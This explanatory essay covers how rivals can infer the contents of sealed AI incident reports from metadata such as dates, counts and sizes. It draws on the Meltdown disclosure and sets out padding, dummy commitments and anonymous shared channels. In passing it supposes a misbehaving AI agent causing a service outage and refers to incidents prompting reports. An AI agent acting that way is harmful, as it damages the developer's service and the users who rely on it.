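Sealing a report hides its contents, but rivals can often still see metadata such as who sent it and when, how long it is, and how many other reports came with it. Observers used clues like these to work out much of Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors, before its planned disclosure on 9 January 2018. The companies involved had kept the flaw secret for seven months, but they had to publish six days early because outsiders could see the fix.

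### How outsiders worked out the flaw

Modern processors save time by carrying out some instructions in advance, even though the results may not be needed. This is called speculative execution. On affected chips, an ordinary program could exploit it to read the memory of the operating system's core, the kernel, which may contain passwords and encryption keys. An operating system can block the attack by removing the kernel from the processor's map of memory while ordinary programs run. The processor then has to switch maps every time a program needs the kernel, which slows it down.

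Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, emailed Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017, according to The Verge's *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months* (2018). He described what became known as Spectre, a related flaw that shared Meltdown's embargo. Other companies joined the embargo as it became clear that they would have to change their products too. Most could prepare their fixes in private, but the developers of Linux, the open-source system that runs most cloud servers, post every change in public.

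The Linux repair had a plausible cover story because researchers at Graz University of Technology had already proposed separating the two memory maps to solve a lesser problem, that of attackers finding out where the kernel was in memory. Developers posted a version of this change at the end of October. On 18 December Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, merged a first set of preparatory patches.

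Two days later, Corbet's *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* (2017) listed what was odd about the work. Its 51 patches would slow computers by about 5%. Developers would normally debate such a fundamental change for years, but Torvalds had accepted the first part at a stage when he usually took only important fixes. Corbet wrote that the work had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". He expected the rest to go into the next version of Linux, 4.16, but his *Kernel page-table isolation merged* (2017) reported on 30 December that Torvalds had already added it to 4.15.

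The most revealing clue came from AMD. The new code treated every processor of the type that Intel and AMD make as insecure, so it would have slowed AMD's chips too. On 26 December, the AMD engineer Tom Lendacky (2017) proposed exempting them in a public message, *x86/cpu, x86/pti: Do not enable PTI on AMD processors*. He wrote that AMD's chips do not allow a program's memory references, "including speculative references", to reach protected kernel data. The patches had already shown that something was wrong with the separation between programs and the kernel, and Lendacky's explanation pointed to speculative references as the cause.

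Outsiders combined these clues over the following week. Below Corbet's notice, a reader, MarcB (2017), pointed out that Microsoft seemed to be making the same change to Windows. On 1 January an anonymous blogger published *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (python sweetness, 2018). The blogger noticed that somebody had removed comments from the code and that the main documentation was missing. The official explanation also seemed too weak, because attackers had regularly found new ways to locate the kernel without anyone rushing to stop them.

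Because employees of Amazon and Google were among the recipients of the developers' emails, the blogger correctly guessed that the flaw threatened the separation between customers who share a cloud server. The blogger also wrongly suspected a new form of Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in memory chips. People can identify a real danger from metadata and still misunderstand its cause.

The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) brought the story to a wide audience on 2 January. It estimated the slowdown at 5 to 30% and argued that such large and hurried changes implied a more serious flaw than the one officially described. The next morning a researcher known as brainsmoke, who was not bound by the embargo, posted evidence of a working attack. The companies published that afternoon. Google explained in *Today's CPU vulnerability*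 (2018) that press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of exploitation.

### Inferring a training run from six commitments

People watching Linux compared two explanations for a rushed change that slowed the system. Its developers would very rarely make such a change to fix a minor leak, but would be much more likely to make it if they faced a serious flaw and a deadline. A rival can make the same comparison with numbers when an AI developer publishes a commitment for each incident.

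Suppose a developer normally commits 2 incidents a month, but 6 during a large training run, when it operates and tests many more agents. If incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k in a month:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The probability of 6 commitments is 16.1% during a training run and 1.2% otherwise. Dividing one by the other gives

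(e^(−6) × 6^6) / (e^(−2) × 2^6) = e^(−4) × 3^6 ≈ 13.4,

because the factor 6! cancels. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it means that a month with 6 commitments favours the training run by about 13 to 1.

How confident the rival should be also depends on what it believed before. If it thought there was a 20% chance of a training run, the odds were 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

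0.25 × 13.4 ≈ 3.3, which is a probability of 3.3 / 4.3 ≈ 77%.

For any other count k, the ratio is e^(−4) × 3^k, so each additional commitment triples the odds. Four commitments raise the probability from 20% to only 27%. A month with no commitments is also informative, because it lowers the probability to less than 0.5%. If the developer makes 6 commitments in each of two months, and the rival assumes that a run would have lasted through both, the probability reaches about 98%.

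The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that incidents are independent. A single fault can produce several reports, and a new monitoring system may find a backlog of old incidents. If such effects also raise the rate to 6 in one ordinary month out of ten, the probability of seeing 6 commitments without a training run is 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 16.1%, or about 2.7%. The likelihood ratio then falls to 6 and the rival's confidence to 60%. The rival would also have to estimate the two rates, perhaps from a public ledger like Anthropic's or from its own experience. It would therefore have reason to look for other evidence, which job advertisements, chip purchases or delayed products might provide.

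### Inferring a cause from a date

A date can connect a sealed report with a public event. Suppose a developer's service fails one afternoon, and a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a misbehaving agent caused the failure. If so, the developer would publish a commitment by the next day with a probability of 80%. At the usual rate of 2 a month, a commitment would appear within any given day by coincidence with a probability of

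1 − e^(−2/30) ≈ 6.4%.

A commitment the next day therefore favours the agent explanation by about 12 to 1 and raises the rival's probability for it from 10% to 58%. It is much stronger evidence than a commitment on a random day because few days follow an outage.

### Lengths and padding

Unlike a hash commitment, which always has the same length, a report encrypted in the ordinary way stays about as long as the original, so anyone who can watch an escrow or a shared mailbox learns its size. A long report suggests a complex incident. Suppose that a quarter of incidents are complex, and that 60% of complex incidents but only 10% of simple ones lead to reports of more than 200,000 bytes. A rival who sees a file above that size should raise its estimate of the probability that the incident was complex from 25% to 67%.

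An exact size can identify a file even more precisely if the rival has a list of candidates, such as leaked drafts. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (2018) measured this risk for 56,517 software packages and found that 83% had a size that no other package shared. The usual remedy is padding, which means adding meaningless data so that files of different lengths become equal. The paper compared several methods on these packages:

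| Padding | Average increase in size | Packages with a unique size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 83% |
| Up to the next multiple of 512 bytes | 14% | Roughly unchanged |
| Padmé | 3% | 3% |
| Up to the next power of two | 43% | 0% |

Small fixed blocks hide little because most files are much larger than a block. Powers of two hide more but can nearly double a file. Padmé, which the paper introduced, rounds a length as one might round a price, with larger steps for larger amounts. For a file of L bytes, it works as follows:

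1. Find the largest power of two that does not exceed L, and call its exponent E.
2. Calculate S, the number of binary digits needed to write E.
3. Round L up to the next multiple of 2^(E − S).

For a report of 70,000 bytes, the largest power of two that does not exceed the length is 2^16, so E is 16. In binary, 16 is 10000, which has five digits, so S is 5. The step is 2^(16−5), or 2,048 bytes, and the report grows to 71,680 bytes, an increase of 2.4%. Padmé pads every report between 69,633 and 71,680 bytes to that same length. The largest percentage increase is for a file of 9 bytes, which grows to 10 bytes, or by 11.1%. For files of up to 2^20 bytes, about a megabyte, Padmé reduces the number of possible lengths from more than a million to 300.

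This works well for a large collection of files but poorly for a few incident reports. A 300,000-byte report grows to 303,104 bytes, so a rival can still easily tell it from the 70,000-byte one and infer that the incident was complex. Reed and Reiter (2021) explain this limit in *Optimally Hiding Object Sizes with Constrained Padding*. If no file may grow by more than 12%, a 300,000-byte report stays identifiable unless another report is between about 268,000 and 336,000 bytes long.

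Reed and Reiter measure the leak in bits. If four reports are equally likely and all have different sizes, an observer who sees the size learns 2 bits, which is enough to identify the report. Padding the reports to two sizes, with two reports each, reduces the leak to 1 bit, and padding them all to one size reduces it to zero. Reed and Reiter look for the padding scheme that reveals the least within a fixed limit on added size, because anyone serving millions of downloads pays for the extra data.

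AI developers send so few reports that they can ignore this limit. They could pad every report to one megabyte, which would make the 70,000-byte report 15 times as large but still easy to send. Logs are harder to pad because some fill gigabytes. A developer could include only the log's hash in the report and supply the log later if a recipient needs it.

Developers that use the same channel should agree on one padded size for their reports. If one pads its reports to one megabyte and another to two, the size reveals the sender. *Minimizing Information Leakage under Padding Constraints* (2022) designs padding jointly for several servers so that an observer learns less about both which server sent a file and which file it was. Even perfect padding does not hide the number of reports or their dates.

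### Fixed publication dates

A developer could publish all its commitments on the last day of each month. Rivals could then no longer connect a commitment with an outage on the 12th, but they could still count six commitments, so the inference about the training run would be just as strong. Publishing once a quarter would hide which month was busy, but rivals could still see that the quarter was busy.

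The average wait is half the interval, or about 15 days with monthly dates. For a commitment, the wait mainly weakens the evidence, because the developer has more time to change its account before it is bound. For a warning that others can read, the wait leaves them exposed. If N other developers each risk repeating the failure at a rate of h a day, an average delay of d days adds about

N × h × d

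repeat incidents per warning. With four other developers, a risk of 10% a month each and a delay of 15 days, this comes to 0.2, or one additional incident for every five warnings. The estimate assumes that a warning always prevents a repeat, which is optimistic, so the real cost of waiting is probably lower.

If reports went out on monthly dates, a report on the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in late May could still have gone out on 30 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. But a report on an incident noticed on 1 July would have come too late.

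### A fixed number of commitments, including dummies

The developer can hide the number of real commitments by publishing the same total every month and filling the unused places with random dummies. Suppose it publishes 8 commitments on the last day of each month. Rivals see 8 whether about 2 are real, as in an ordinary month, or about 6 are, as during a training run.

The arrangement fails when there are more than 8 incidents in a month. Under a Poisson distribution, the probability of this is 15% at a rate of 6 a month and 0.024% at a rate of 2. A ninth commitment is therefore about 640 times as likely during a training run, and seeing one would raise an observer's suspicion of a run from 20% to more than 99%. Most training months would reveal nothing, but the occasional overflow would reveal more than a count of six did without dummies.

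The developer could hold the ninth report until the next month. In the first month of a training run, this would delay about 5% of reports on average, each by an extra month. The developer could also offer 12 places instead of 8, which would reduce the chance of an overflow in a training month to 0.9%. The four extra dummy reports would take almost no effort to produce.

Waiting times improve if the developer spreads the 8 places evenly over the month, one every 3.75 days, and lets reports queue for them. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait, measured in places, as

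1/2 + ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of places that contain real reports. In ordinary months ρ is 0.25 and the wait averages 2.5 days. During a long training run ρ is 0.75 and the wait averages 7.5 days. Rivals never see an overflow, but warnings are slowest when the developer has the most incidents to report.

Dummies also work only while the commitments stay closed. If the developer opens every real report after 90 days, rivals can count the openings and detect the training run three months late. That may be acceptable if the model is already on sale by then. If rivals themselves receive the reports, they know which messages are real as soon as they read them, so dummies hide the number of warnings only from outsiders.

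### Submission through a shared channel

Several developers could submit their commitments to one ledger that omits the senders' names. Suppose there are five, each with a normal rate of 2 a month, and one of them, B, may have started a training run. The expected total is 10 without the run and 14 with it. If 14 commitments appear, the likelihood ratio is

e^(−4) × (14/10)^14 ≈ 2.0,

so a rival that thought there was a 20% chance that B was training should now think 34%, compared with 77% if B published alone. A participant can do slightly better by subtracting its own 2 commitments. It then compares the remaining 12 with an expected 8 and reaches 37%. As with pooled totals, the other four can together subtract their own numbers to find B's, unless dummies disguise it.

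The channel must also prevent observers from matching the time B sends a message with the time a new entry appears. A mix, which is a server that collects messages and releases them together in random order, can do this. If it waits for five messages and the five developers submit 10 a month between them, a message arrives every three days and waits six days on average. The delay is shorter in larger groups, and with 500 companies each submitting at the same rate, the average wait would be under an hour and a half.

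Network researchers have studied this conflict in general. According to *Evaluating Tor-based Location Privacy for Ethereum Validators* (2026), Das and colleagues concluded that a system can achieve only two of three properties: strong anonymity, low bandwidth and low delay. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) compares this result with other theoretical limits and finds that the minimum overhead falls considerably if users accept a weaker form of privacy. In *Studying the anonymity trilemma with a discrete-event mix network simulator*, Piotrowska (2021) built a tool for testing how the mixing method, traffic volume and dummy messages affect anonymity and delay in a particular network.

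For incident reports, low bandwidth is the obvious property to give up. Each of the five developers could send one encrypted one-megabyte message every day, whether or not it had anything to report, for a total of only 150 megabytes a month. A real report would wait just over half a day on average, and an observer would see the same traffic all year. The developers would have to follow this schedule permanently, because a company that started sending dummy messages when it began a training run would reveal the run.

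| Arrangement | What a rival can infer while reports are sealed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Dates and monthly numbers | None |
| All commitments at the end of the month | Monthly numbers | 15 days |
| Eight at the end of the month, with dummies | An overflow in 15% of training months | 15 days |
| Eight spread over the month, with a queue | Nothing from dates or numbers | 2.5 days, or 7.5 during a training run |
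| Shared channel that releases five at a time | The combined number | 6 days |
| Shared channel with one message a day from each developer | Nothing from dates or numbers | Just over half a day |

Daily messages are clearly the best choice on these measures, but they need either one operator that all the developers trust to shuffle the messages or several operators that are unlikely to collude. They also can't hide which developer sent a report if the report's contents reveal it.

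### Breaking the schedule for an urgent warning

Some warnings can't wait even half a day, but if a developer publishes outside its schedule only after serious incidents, everyone knows that an unscheduled report is serious. Corbet drew a similar conclusion when Torvalds accepted a large change at a stage reserved for important fixes.

A developer can at least compare the costs. Suppose that an unscheduled warning would reveal information worth $2 million to rivals, and that a repeat of the incident would cost $50 million. If four other developers each have a 10% chance per month of repeating it, every day of delay adds 0.013 expected incidents, or about $670,000 in expected harm. Waiting more than three days would do more expected harm than the leak. But most of that harm would fall on others, so the developer is likely to wait too long. An agreement could correct for this by setting the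 threshold for an emergency in advance and having someone other than the developer decide whether an incident meets it.

Secrecy can also slow down the people who have to fix the problem. TechTarget (2018) reports that one of Google's incident responders learned of the processor flaws 45 days after the chipmakers did. eWeek quotes the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman as saying that some kernel developers heard nothing until 25 October, and then only rumours. CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that issues widely used security alerts, learned of the flaws when the public did. Its first alert listed replacing the processor as the only solution, and CERT took a few days to change that advice to installing the patches.

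The early publication also caused problems. The Verge reports that some antivirus makers were not ready, so their programs blocked the patches, and that Google released the code for an important fix a day late. Another week might have prevented some of this. But Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing security flaws, told The Verge that the response was probably the best possible. With dozens of companies involved, telling more people earlier would have improved the fixes but also made an early leak more likely.

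### Reactions that reveal a sealed report

None of these arrangements would have kept Meltdown secret, because outsiders could see how people acted on the reports without seeing the reports themselves. They saw the Linux patches and two notices from cloud providers. Amazon warned customers on 14 December that it would restart servers on 5 January, and Microsoft scheduled cloud maintenance for 10 January. Neither notice gave a reason, but The Register connected both with the flaw.

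Others may notice how an AI developer reacts to an incident. It might pause a training run, withdraw a feature, restrict what its agents can do or suddenly change how a model responds to certain requests. Even if OpenAI had sealed everything about the July attack, competitors might have noticed the effects of putting its largest planned training run on hold. Suppose that an unplanned pause follows half of a developer's serious incidents but occurs in only 5% of other months, for example because of faulty hardware. A pause is then 10 times as likely after a serious incident as in another month, so seeing one raises a 5% suspicion of an incident to 34%, even if the developer's commitments reveal nothing.

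Decoy reactions are much more expensive than decoy reports. A dummy commitment takes a fraction of a second to compute, but if a training run costs $1 million a day, pausing it for two days every month as a decoy costs $2 million a month. It is cheaper to include repairs in routine updates, where a security fix looks like any other change, but users remain exposed until the next update. Attempts to disguise a repair can also attract attention, as the missing comments in the Linux code did.

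Other companies may reveal a secret flaw when they talk about their own products. AMD had a commercial motive to explain why its processors did not need the patch. An AI developer whose agents lack a rival's flaw would have a similar motive to tell customers so, and its explanation could reveal what the flaw is. An agreement on sharing reports should therefore cover what recipients may say about their own products while a report is sealed.

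Meltdown stayed secret for only 16 days after the first Linux patches were in place. If a developer expects outsiders to notice its repair, it should therefore write its public warning and brief the people who will have to explain it before starting the visible work. Otherwise, rivals and attackers may start looking for the flaw before the companies at risk know how to protect themselves.
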